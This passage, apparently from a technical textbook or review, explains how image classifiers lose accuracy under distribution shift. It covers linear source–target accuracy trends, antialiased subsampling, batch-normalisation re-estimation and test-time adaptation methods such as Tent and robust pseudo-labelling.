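In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether the regular pattern holds for other shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, including CNNs, transformers, nearest neighbours, random forests and logistic regression, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. Applying the probit function Φ⁻¹ to both accuracies brings the points closest to a straight line. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. R² measures how well the line fits, with 1 for a perfect fit.

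| Source and target | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → a rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 → the same classes from ImageNet photographs | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 → artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet → Recht and colleagues' test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images → later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras → new locations, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
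| Wildlife cameras → new locations, trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10 → random noise on each pixel | 0.44 | – |

Where a line fits the relationship between source and target accuracy well, the network with the higher source accuracy is likely to be more accurate on the target too. But target accuracy is usually well below source accuracy, so a high source accuracy does not mean that the loss will be small.

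Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give each network a skill s and each image a difficulty t, and let the probability of a correct answer be Φ(s − t). If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy A satisfies

Φ⁻¹(A) = (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1).

For two test sets with means μ₁, μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁, σ₂, eliminating s gives a straight line:

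Φ⁻¹(A₂) = u · Φ⁻¹(A₁) + v, with u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1).

Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and the new images are harder by 0.5. A network that scores 95% on the old images then scores 90.2% on the new ones, and one that scores 85% falls to 75.3%. The better network loses about half as many points even though it has no special resistance to the shift.

Miller and colleagues derive a line from geometry instead. Let the two classes have labels y = 1 and y = −1, with images normally distributed around yμ and the same variance σ² in all d dimensions. A linear classifier with weights w answers by the sign of w · x, so its source accuracy is Φ(w · μ/(σ‖w‖)). Now let the shift replace μ by aμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ by cσ. The target accuracy becomes

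Φ( (a/c) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + (b/(cσ)) · (w · Δ)/‖w‖ ).

In many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to w, so the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, leaving a line with slope a/c. By this derivation, a line should fail if the shift depends on w, as adversarial changes do, if the classifier has learned about Δ from other training data, or if the noise changes shape as well as size. Miller and colleagues tested the last case on CIFAR-10 by replacing ordinary pixel noise with noise that has the same covariance as the photographs, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

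The failure with the most serious practical consequences is on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images. The target images come from a hospital that contributed no training data and that stains and photographs its samples differently. Among models with about 95% source accuracy, target accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Strong data augmentation narrowed this range but did not remove it.

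The relation can even reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy training data, combined with many features that are irrelevant to the task, can make models with higher source accuracy less accurate on the target. Roughly, a model can use irrelevant features to memorise wrong labels, which may lower its accuracy only slightly on the source but a lot once those features change. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on target error for linear classifiers, which establishes conditions under which the relation fails but not how common those conditions are.

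The line also gives a fairer way to compare networks, because a network with high source accuracy will usually have high target accuracy as well. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines effective robustness as the accuracy beyond what the line predicts:

effective robustness = target accuracy − β(source accuracy),

where β is the line fitted to ordinary models. On the ImageNet line above, a network with 80% on the original test set should get 68.6% on the new one. If it gets 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. A positive value is not enough to make a training method useful. Suppose a method lowers source accuracy from 80% to 70% and gives 60% on the new images. The line predicts 57.5%, so effective robustness is 2.5 points, yet target accuracy is 8.6 points lower than before. The same study therefore also measures relative robustness,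 the plain change in target accuracy. None of its 204 models had large values of both.

Training against adversarial changes lowered average accuracy on altered MNIST digits but had no such effect on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set, where Recht and colleagues found one such network almost exactly on the line. Results on this question depend on the choice of models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reproduces an earlier finding that resistance to adversarial changes correlates with robustness to corruptions (0.65) and to other shifts (0.69), but only in a set of models similar to the original one. In a broad set of models, neither correlation was significant. Comparisons of a handful of architectures may likewise depend on which ones are included.

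### Is convolution to blame?

The accuracy loss does not seem specific to CNNs, at least on the rebuilt test sets. Random features and Fisher vectors, two methods that predate CNNs, lost 12.5 and 11.0 points, about as much as the weaker CNNs. In Miller and colleagues' tests, the older methods also lay on the same line as the CNNs when accuracy under shift was plotted against source accuracy. On these shifts, CNNs differ from the older methods mainly in their higher source accuracy.

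The vision transformer, the main alternative to the CNN today, turns an image into a sequence of vectors and uses self-attention to relate distant parts of the image to one another (Gupta and Passerone, 2025, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*). In principle, this might make it less dependent than a CNN on local details that change.

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *CNS-Bench*, using images whose style or weather changes gradually. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program, and trained a small add-on for each combination of class and shift. Increasing the add-on's weight gradually adds snow to a scene, for example, while keeping its layout. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, including fog, sandstorm, cartoon and tattoo, with about 32,000 images at each of six levels, one of which is unshifted.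 An automatic filter removes images that no longer show their class. When people checked the remaining images, they found that about 1% still failed to show it.

Their score compares how much a network's error E rises with how much that of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, rises:

score = Σ (E(s) − E(0)) / Σ (E_AlexNet(s) − E_AlexNet(0)), summed over the levels s of a shift and then averaged over the shifts.

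A lower score is better. The networks in the table have similar numbers of parameters and trained on the same labelled ImageNet images.

| Network | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | older CNN | 0.79 |
| ConvNeXt | modern CNN | 0.69 |
| ViT | transformer, original training recipe | 0.93 |
| DeiT3 | transformer, newer training recipe | 0.61 |
| VMamba | state-space model, which reads the image as a sequence | 0.57 |

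Both CNNs did better than the original transformer and worse than the one trained with the newer recipe. The two transformers differ by 0.32, four times the difference between DeiT3 and ConvNeXt. Training thus seems to matter more than whether a network uses convolution, though the best CNN is still somewhat behind the best transformer even though the CNN has higher source accuracy. The ranking also changes with the type of shift and its strength. For instance, the original ViT does best on a slight painting style but falls behind as the style gets stronger. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that generated images may also differ from real ones in ways that affect some networks more than others.

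Hendrycks and colleagues found much the same on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 real photographs that they chose because networks misclassify them. DeiT-small, a transformer, classified 19.0% correctly, and Res2Net-50, a CNN of similar size, classified 14.6% correctly. The transformer had trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Mixup alone raised the accuracy of another CNN by 4.4 points, as much as the gap between DeiT-small and Res2Net-50.

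### More data from the same source, and more data of other kinds

Adding training images from the same source raises target accuracy only as much as expected from the higher source accuracy, so it does not improve effective robustness. Miller and colleagues trained models on between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and found that all of them stayed on the line for the full training set (R² = 0.99). Models trained for longer also stayed on this line.

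ImageNet-A, often cited as evidence that data has little effect on robustness, consists of pictures that two ResNet-50 networks misclassified. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded pictures for 200 easily distinguishable ImageNet classes and discarded every picture that either network classified correctly in any of ten crops or gave more than 15% probability of belonging to its correct class. They then picked clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the network filter, a limit on repeats of the same confusion cut these to 1,452, and 80 were included in the dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of the pictures correctly.

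A newly trained ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 2.17%. First training it on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in 21,000 classes, raised this to 11.41%, a gain of 9.24 points from ten times the data. Replacing the network's building blocks with those of Res2Net raised accuracy by 12.4 points without any extra data.

Both figures need careful interpretation because the selection process removed nearly every picture that a ResNet-50 classifies correctly. Almost any change to the network or its training will make it fail on somewhat different pictures, and so raise its score. This cannot be the whole explanation, since DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, also scored only about 2%. The 2% accuracy on ImageNet-A also understates how well a ResNet-50 handles ordinary new photographs, where its accuracy falls by about 11 points.

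For the same reason, ImageNet-A is an odd test of adaptation. Fine-tuning the ResNet-50 on 80% of the dataset (6,000 labelled pictures) left its accuracy on the rest below 2%. The pictures have little in common except that a network got them wrong, so training on some may not help much with the others. Fog or a new scanner changes every image in a similar way, so a network can learn more from examples of the change.

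Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion about data in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained a large CNN, ResNet-101x3, on between 1 million and 13 million ImageNet-21K images, fine-tuned it on ImageNet and tested it on a range of shifted datasets. Using the full set instead of the smallest, and training for ten times as many steps, lowered the error by 20 to 30%, which would take a network from an error of 40% to between 28 and 32%. Replacing a ResNet-50 with the larger network lowered the error by a further 5 to 20%.

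The two studies conflict less than they seem to. On ImageNet-A the extra data lowered the ResNet-50's error from 97.8% to 88.6%, a relative reduction of 9%. Djolonga and colleagues used a much larger network, trained it for longer and tested it on images that were mostly not selected to defeat CNNs. Their results also suggest that the effects of network size, training length and data depend on one another. The longest training run gave worse results than a shorter one unless the network had the full dataset, and they expect large gains from data only when the network has enough capacity.

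Neither study tests more data of exactly the original kind, since ImageNet-21K adds some 20,000 classes. This may be why its effect seems to differ from that of extra CIFAR-10 images. Djolonga and colleagues report that scale improved accuracy markedly on shifted images but only marginally on ordinary ImageNet. The line relating accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet set to ordinary ImageNet accuracy has a slope of 1.11, so it would predict only marginal gains on the rebuilt set too.

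Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered without new training data. During training, networks usually see random crops, in which objects appear larger or smaller than in the test images. Djolonga and colleagues found that choosing a better test resolution improved accuracy on ImageNet-A and on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual poses.

In the same study, networks that coped better with shifted images also tended to learn new tasks better from 1,000 labelled examples, with a correlation of 0.73 across 39 models. The correlation fell to 0.12 when ImageNet accuracy was subtracted from the robustness score. Good networks tend to do both, but whether a network copes unusually well for its ImageNet accuracy is a very weak predictor of how well it will learn from so few examples.

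### Does broad training teach robustness?

The largest vision models learn from images collected across the web. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. It can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a written description of each class. It does much better than ImageNet-trained networks on the usual shifted versions of ImageNet.

One explanation is that training on varied images teaches a network to ignore irrelevant changes. Miller and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the wildlife cameras, where pretraining on ImageNet moved models off the line for models trained from scratch. ImageNet includes objects photographed from many angles, which may help with cameras in new positions. For satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead, the same pretraining only moved models along the line.

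The other explanation is that the web already contains images like those in the tests. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and easily found the noise, blur, weather and compression effects of ImageNet-C, the standard set of corrupted ImageNet photographs. They also cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who showed that datasets of unusual styles overlap with LAION. A sketch is therefore probably not out-of-distribution for CLIP, though it is for a network trained only on photographs.

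This makes recent progress hard to interpret. *DINOv3* (2025) reports gains over its predecessor of 10 points on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, 6 on sketches and 13 on ObjectNet. The model learns from images without labels or captions and comes close to the best caption-trained models on several of these tests, so captions do not seem essential. But we cannot tell from these results how much of the gain comes from training on similar images. Researchers still use the old tests. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) treats the rebuilt ImageNet set, sketches, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R as out-of-distribution for CLIP.

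The cleanest way to separate the explanations is to remove the similar images from the training set and train again. Li and colleagues instead invented six distortions that the web is unlikely to contain and applied them at five strengths to ImageNet test photographs in 16 broad classes. They also took one large transformer, already trained on two billion LAION images and then on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 training images with the same distortions. The table therefore shows both how well broad training prepared the transformer and how much a network can still recognise in the distorted images.

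| Distortion | Accuracy before fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| Brightness changed in a checkerboard pattern | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Shifted segments and colours ("glitched") | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Image rebuilt from bent vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Overlaid patches of other images ("stickers") | 24.6 | 67.4 |
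| Mean of the six distortions | 57.2 | 87.7 |

Broad training appears to help both by teaching a network something that carries over to new distortions and by making some distortions familiar. A broadly trained network reaches 57% accuracy on distortions that were probably absent from its training data, where guessing would give about 6%. It still loses 42.6 points, and fine-tuning recovers about 30 of them, raising mean accuracy to 87.7%. On ImageNet-C, broadly trained models keep high accuracy even at strong distortion levels, and familiarity with those distortions probably explains part of the difference.

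It is uncertain how large a part unfamiliarity plays. As part of their evidence that their images are less familiar, Li and colleagues point out that models find them harder. But an image can be hard for other reasons, and they set the highest distortion strength so that either people or a standard transformer could only guess. Their more direct measure is the statistical distance from LAION, computed on a CLIP model's features, which is about 70 for the new distortions and 40 for ImageNet-C.

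Robustness also depends on more than familiarity with the test images, since networks trained on the same images can differ. In CNS-Bench, where lower scores are better, the original ViT scored 0.93 after training on ImageNet labels. Pretraining with labels on the much larger ImageNet-21K improved this to 0.72. DINO and MoCo v3, which first learn from the ordinary ImageNet images without labels, scored 0.64 and 0.67, though a third such method, MAE, scored 0.73. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that learning without labels improves robustness more than extra labelled data does. However, DeiT3 reached 0.61 with labels and no extra images, so the original ViT may be a weak baseline. Modern training recipes also tend to use strong data augmentation, which can make the training images more like the shifted ones.

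Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet but never on CIFAR-10, restricted their answers to the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and tested them on the original and rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets. The gap between the two accuracies was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10 but did not disappear. Part of the usual loss therefore seems to come from fitting peculiarities of the original CIFAR-10 data. The remaining gap suggests that the rebuilt set is harder for current networks, although people do about equally well on both.

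For years, people recognized distorted images better than networks did. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues found a large gap, but by 2021 the same group had published a paper titled *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision*. Li and colleagues, who include Geirhos, tested 19 people on their new distortions, giving them 2.5 seconds to look at each image. The best of their 58 models did about as well as the best person on the mosaic, glitched and vertical-line images, and far better on the other three distortions. People still beat every model on the strongest vertical lines, and they outperformed older CNNs such as the ResNets by a particularly wide margin on the mosaic, glitched and vertical-line images.

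Networks can now match people on at least some unfamiliar distortions, although choosing the best of 58 models for each distortion favours the models a little, and people might do better with more time. Similar accuracy does not imply similar perception, however. Li and colleagues measured whether people and models misclassify the same images, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The values ranged from 0 to 0.4, no higher than in the 2021 study with older models. Li and colleagues suspect that the best models partly rely on the background. This would help on these images, because the distortions keep the object's original background, but could mislead the models when an object appears in a new setting.

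## Subsampling and normalisation: where the network's design fails on shifted images

Subsampling and batch normalisation, two standard parts of a CNN, both add to the loss of accuracy on shifted images. Convolution itself does not seem to be the main cause. Subsampling makes the network's output depend on an object's exact position, and batch normalisation relies on averages from the training images that no longer fit once the images change. The subsampling problem is hard to fix after training, but a few dozen unlabelled images from the target distribution are often enough to correct part of the normalisation problem.

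### Moving the map and keeping the answer

Textbooks and papers often describe CNNs as "invariant" to the position of an object. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trace this belief partly to a confusion between two properties. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, defines both. Let x be an image, S an operation that moves it by some number of pixels, and F a layer or a whole network. F is equivariant if its output moves with the image,

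F(S(x)) = S(F(x)),

and invariant if its output stays the same,

F(S(x)) = F(x).

A classifier needs invariance, which means giving a 7 the same label wherever it appears in the image. Convolution alone provides only equivariance, so if the 7 moves three pixels to the right, its feature maps do too. Many modern CNNs achieve invariance by averaging each feature map over all its positions before the last layer (global average pooling), because moving a map does not change its average. Azulay and Weiss (2018) show in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that such a CNN produces the same output wherever a pattern lies, even a pattern unlike anything in its training set, as long as the network never subsamples.

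Mehlig's digit network has no such averaging. Its last layer has a separate weight for each position in each map, so a stroke's effect on the output depends on where it appears. This kind of last layer, together with centred training digits, may explain why the plain CNN did so badly on MNIST-C's off-centre digits.

Subsampling breaks the argument even for networks that do average. Zhang's example is a row of eight values, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, whose ends join up, so that a value pushed off one end comes back at the other. Max-pooling in pairs keeps the larger value of each pair:

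(0, 0) (1, 1) (0, 0) (1, 1) → 0, 1, 0, 1.

If the row moves one place to the left, the pairs fall differently:

(0, 1) (1, 0) (0, 1) (1, 0) → 1, 1, 1, 1.

The pattern is the same as before, but the output is not a shifted copy of the earlier one. Its average has doubled from 0.5 to 1, so global average pooling passes the difference to the last layer.

A shift of two places does produce a shifted copy of the pooled map, and each further round of pooling in pairs doubles the distance required. Mehlig's network has two rounds, so its final maps follow the digit exactly only if it moves by a multiple of four pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of one shift in 16. Azulay and Weiss put the distance at 60 pixels for InceptionResNetV2, a large ImageNet network, or one shift in 3,600.

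According to the sampling theorem from signal processing, samples capture a signal fully only if their rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. A detector that responds only when a corner is exactly at its centre produces a map of sharp spikes, which have high frequencies. Keeping every other value in the map may keep a spike or miss it. Engineers call the resulting errors aliasing.

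### How often one pixel changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss measured how much this matters in practice. They took six ready-made networks, three from each of two software packages, and 1,000 random ImageNet images, and changed each image by one pixel in four ways:

- They moved the edges of a crop diagonally by one pixel.
- They shrank the image to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background of the size the network expects, and moved it by one pixel.
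- They did the same with a background filled in from the colours nearby.
- They left the small image in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

People cannot see any of these changes. The table covers five of the six networks and two of the four tests, and gives the share of images for which the network's top answer changed.

| Network (software package) | Crop moved by one pixel (%) | Small image on black moved by one pixel (%) |
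|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5 | 11 |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2 | 18 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14 | 29 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1 | 20 |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8 | 19 |

These rates measure how often the prediction changes, not how often it is wrong. Some changes turn a wrong answer into a right one or into another wrong one, so average accuracy may hardly move. The probability of the top class changed by 3 to 9 percentage points on average, so the changes are not all close calls between two classes. The two copies of ResNet-50 differ by more than a factor of two on the first test, which suggests that training details matter as well as the design.

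The instability grows with depth. When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the early layers of these networks, shifting the image by one pixel changed the answer less than 5% of the time. The rate rose as they used deeper layers, as expected if each round of subsampling adds to the problem.

All six networks had trained on random crops, so they had already seen most objects in many positions. Azulay and Weiss argue that this data augmentation did not teach the networks to ignore position in general because of how the photographs are framed. In ImageNet, nearly every picture of a Tibetan terrier is a close-up with the face in the centre, and a network can fit the training set perfectly by learning to ignore small shifts only in pictures like these. To test this, they measured how typical each test image was by its similarity to its ten nearest training images, using a ResNet-50's features.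 A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer for the most typical images, but it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones, even though the test used the same kind of crop as the training.

Any stability a CNN has learned is strongest on images like its training images, so under distribution shift it is likely to be weaker on the target images, where the network already makes more mistakes.

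### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang's remedy is the standard one in signal processing, which is to blur a signal before subsampling it. He splits max-pooling into two steps. The program first takes the maximum of every pair of neighbours, including overlapping pairs, and then keeps every other result. For the row above, the overlapping maxima are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The first step is equivariant and only the second does harm, so Zhang puts the blur between them. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ on a value's left neighbour, the value itself and its right neighbour, the maxima become

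0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75.

Subsampling now gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the moved one. The two outputs still differ, but by less than before, and they have the same average.

Blurring gives a network some of the robustness to shifts that it would otherwise have to learn from shifted training images. Zhang trained a VGG13 network on CIFAR-10 without shifted images, and it gave two randomly shifted copies of a picture the same label 88.1% of the time. A blur five values wide raised this agreement to 96.3% and raised accuracy on shifted pictures from 87.4% to 92.6%. When the training set included shifted images, the blur raised agreement from 96.6% to 98.4% but lowered accuracy slightly, from 93.8% to 93.2%.

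The gains were smaller on ImageNet. With the strongest blur, a ResNet-50 gave two shifted copies of an image the same label 2.1 percentage points more often. The three blurs Zhang tried raised its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, compared with 1.2 points from doubling the number of layers. The blur also lowered the mean error on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C from 60.6% to 58.1%, although Zhang had not designed it for corruptions. Most of the accuracy loss from corruption remained.

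Azulay and Weiss tested antialiased networks themselves and call the method a partial solution at best. Shifting a small image by one pixel on a black background still changed the network's answer about 15% of the time, and the rate reached 20% for untypical images. They attribute this to the steps after the blur. Suppose blurring turns a single spike into 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 (leaving out the division by 16). Subsampling then keeps either 4, 4 or 1, 6, 1, depending on where the spike lies. Both add up to 8, so the total doesn't depend on the spike's position. But if the next layer sets everything below 5 to zero, nothing remains in the first case and a 6 remains in the second. Blurring guarantees invariance only in a network without such thresholds, which could not learn much.

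Stronger augmentation with shrunken, shifted images made CIFAR-10 networks more stable on such images, but mostly within the range of sizes used in training. A small CNN with no subsampling was perfectly invariant on CIFAR-10, even for image sizes absent from its training set, and about as accurate as the same network with subsampling. However, both were only about 80% accurate, well below the 95% or more of good CIFAR-10 networks, and the computation needed without subsampling becomes very large for bigger images.

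*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) keeps subsampling but changes how it is done. Its method, adaptive polyphase sampling, chooses which values to keep by comparing them, instead of always starting from the first. In Zhang's row the choice is between 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, and a rule that always takes the set with the larger values picks the second for both versions of the row. The invariance is perfect only for images whose opposite edges join up, as in the paper's main tests. When a real camera moves, new material enters at one edge and old material leaves at the other.

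### Learning that position does not matter

Biscione and Bowers tested much larger shifts. They resized simple images, such as MNIST digits, items of clothing and rendered objects, to 50 by 50 pixels and put them at the left edge of a black 224-by-224 canvas. They trained seven CNNs on the images in that position until the networks were at least 95% accurate. They then tested the networks on the same images all over the canvas, so any loss of accuracy came from position alone.

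Of the networks that started from random weights, only DenseNet-121 was consistently accurate in the new positions. AlexNet and VGG16 did no better than guessing. An antialiased version of another VGG16 did only slightly better than the ordinary version, which suggests that blurring helps little with large shifts. Adding global average pooling to VGG16 gave it about 98% accuracy across the canvas, but ResNet-50 failed even though it already has global average pooling, and Biscione and Bowers do not know why.

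Pretraining on ImageNet helped every network. Networks that then learned a digit in one place could recognise it in most others, although ImageNet contains nothing much like these images. Pretraining on simpler data could have the same effect if the objects appeared all over the canvas, but usually only when the earlier images were at least as complex as the later ones. Later training could also weaken this ability. After networks were trained on ShapeNet objects all over the canvas and then only at the left edge, their accuracy on the full canvas fell to 79.6%.

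This is compatible with Azulay and Weiss's finding that ImageNet networks are unstable, because a network can recognise a digit in most positions and still classify some photographs differently when they shift by a pixel. A network that has learned to ignore position does not need new examples in every position, which is the more useful result for adaptation. The number of labelled examples needed for a new kind of image therefore depends partly on what the network learned before.

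### Rotation and size

An ordinary CNN has no built-in equivariance to rotation or changes in size. A filter with its large weights in a horizontal row responds to horizontal strokes. Rotating the image by 90 degrees makes those strokes vertical, and the filter's response mostly disappears instead of rotating with the image. Other filters may detect the vertical strokes, but only if training has produced them. A 3 by 3 filter that matches a thin stroke covers only part of the same stroke at three times the size.

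The network has to learn these invariances from examples, and it learns them imperfectly. When Azulay and Weiss enlarged small images by a single pixel, the more modern networks changed their top answer close to 30% of the time, about as often as when they shifted the images. Zhang, like Azulay and Weiss, notes that some researchers have designed networks to handle rotation or scale. Azulay and Weiss warn that guaranteed invariance may lower accuracy where photographers' habits make an object's position and size informative.

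### Batch normalisation with outdated averages

Batch normalisation causes a different kind of failure, which involves the whole image and not its position. For each feature map, or channel, it computes

x̂ = (x − μ)/σ, followed by x′ = γ x̂ + β,

where x is a value in the map, μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are the learned scale and offset. In use, μ and σ are normally the averages stored from training.

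Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical input of 0.5 is normalised to (0.5 − 0.5)/0.1 = 0, the typical value the next layer received in training. If fog brightens every image and raises the channel's average to 0.7, the typical input is normalised to (0.7 − 0.5)/0.1 = 2.

The effect is larger than it looks because the next step sets negative values to zero. If the values are normally distributed, with γ = 1 and β = 0, that step zeroes half of them on ordinary images but only about 2% in fog, and the average output rises from 0.4 to 2.0. A channel that marks a few places in an ordinary image is active nearly everywhere in a foggy one, and the same may happen in hundreds of other channels.

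The remedy is to measure μ and σ again on the new images, which requires no labels. If the new mean is 0.7, subtracting it brings the typical input back to 0. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five strengths to 50,000 photographs. A concurrent paper, *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), reports a similar improvement.

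| Network | Accuracy with stored statistics (%) | With statistics from 8 images (%) | With statistics from thousands of images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.2 | 48.6 | 50.7 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix augmentation | 48.3 | 56.3 | 59.8 |
| ResNet-50 with two strong augmentations | 58.1 | 62.2 | 64.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 with the same two | 65.2 | 68.2 | 70.3 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 gained 11.5 points, more than four times what blurring gave the same design. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet is 76.1%. If a network trained on plenty of corrupted images could match that accuracy on them, the gain would close 31% of the gap, or 11.5/(76.1 − 39.2). Strong corruptions destroy detail, so the highest achievable accuracy is probably lower and the share recovered larger.

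Statistics from a small batch are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues mix them with the stored ones. For n new images,

μ = N/(N + n) · μ(stored) + n/(N + n) · μ(new),

and likewise for the variance, where N sets how many images the stored value counts for. In the fog example, with N = 16 and n = 8, the mean becomes (2/3) · 0.5 + (1/3) · 0.7 = 0.57. With N = 16, even a single image helped. Without the stored statistics, the network needed about eight images just to match its unadapted accuracy, and most of the gain had arrived by 32.

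Networks built without batch normalisation are also fragile, so it does not seem to be the cause. Schneider and colleagues tested ResNet-50s without it, and these did somewhat better than the ordinary network with stored statistics but clearly worse than the ordinary network with new statistics. Corruptions seem to disturb the internal values of any network, and batch normalisation stores the relevant averages where a program can easily correct them.

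That the correction works also says something about the network. The features it needs must still be present in the corrupted image, at the wrong level or contrast. Other shifts evidently lack this property:

- On ImageNet-A, the photographs that defeated ResNet-50s, the error stayed above 99%.
- On Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test set, new statistics gave no improvement.
- On ObjectNet's household objects, the error fell only from 78.2% to 76.0%.
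- On the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, it fell from 63.8% to 59.9%.

New normalisation statistics also did not improve the ImageNet-C accuracy of a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and a larger version did slightly worse with them. Such broad training apparently already keeps the averages used for normalisation stable when images shift.

### Learning from the network's own guesses

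Re-estimating the statistics leaves γ and β as they were. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adjust these as well, using the network's own uncertainty. This is a form of test-time adaptation, which means changing a model during use and without labels. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p(k) log p(k), summed over the classes k.

For the handwritten 7 that got 87% for "7", 12% for "1" and very little for the other digits, H is 0.48. It would be 0 for a completely certain answer and 2.3 if all ten digits were equally likely. Tent works as follows:

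1. The program discards the stored means and standard deviations and computes new ones from the current batch of target images.
2. The network classifies the batch, and the program computes the average entropy of its answers.
3. The program works out how a small change in each γ and β would affect the entropy, and moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. All other weights stay fixed.
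4. The next batch arrives, and the program repeats the steps with the new γ and β.

The method relies on the fact that a network's confident answers are more often right than its uncertain ones, even on corrupted images. If a change to γ and β makes the network more confident across the whole batch, it has probably undone part of the corruption. With a single image the method would be pointless, because the program could lower the entropy by giving all the probability to the current top answer. Sharing γ and β across a batch makes this harder. These parameters are less than 1% of the total, and when Wang and colleagues adjusted all the weights instead, the network never did better than without adaptation.

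On ImageNet-C, new normalisation statistics alone gave an error of 49.9%, and Tent lowered it to 44.0%. Wang and colleagues also adapted a network from SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street, to the handwritten digits of MNIST. The error was 18.2% without adaptation, 15.7% with new statistics, 10.0% after one pass of Tent through the unlabelled test digits and 8.2% after ten. If the ceiling is about 99% accuracy, as for Mehlig's network, one pass recovered about 48% of the lost accuracy and ten passes about 58%.

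In the opposite direction, a network trained on MNIST misread 71.3% of the house numbers, and adapting it with Tent raised the error to 79.8%. The house numbers are in colour and vary far more than MNIST's clean, grey digits. Tent makes the network more certain of its answers, and because most of those answers were already wrong, it probably reinforced mostly wrong ones. Methods that could also use the labelled source images during adaptation reduced the error to 38.7%.

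Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, compared Tent's approach with pseudo-labelling. In that method one copy of the network, the teacher, labels the target images, and another copy, the student, trains on those labels as if they were correct. The program then updates the teacher from the student and repeats. Some of the labels are bound to be wrong, and the usual loss, −log p, punishes the student heavily for disagreeing with them. If the student gives the teacher's label a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6. Rusak and colleagues replace it with

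loss = (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

With q = 0.5, the loss in this case is 1.8 and can never exceed 2, so a few bad labels have less influence. This method is called robust pseudo-labelling.

The table gives their ImageNet-C results as mean corruption error (lower is better), which is the network's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the corruptions.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-101 trained on 3.5 billion images |
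|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.7 | 51.7 |
| New statistics only | 62.2 | 51.8 |
| Tent | 53.5 | – |
| Entropy, with settings tuned again | 51.6 | 40.8 |
| Robust pseudo-labelling | 50.5 | 40.9 |

For the ResNet-50, new statistics account for more than half of the total improvement. For the broadly trained network, they give no improvement, and the whole gain comes from learning γ and β. This matters because by 2026 researchers were applying test-time adaptation to models such as CLIP. The approach does not depend on convolution either, since a vision transformer went from 62.3 to 43.5 with a related method.

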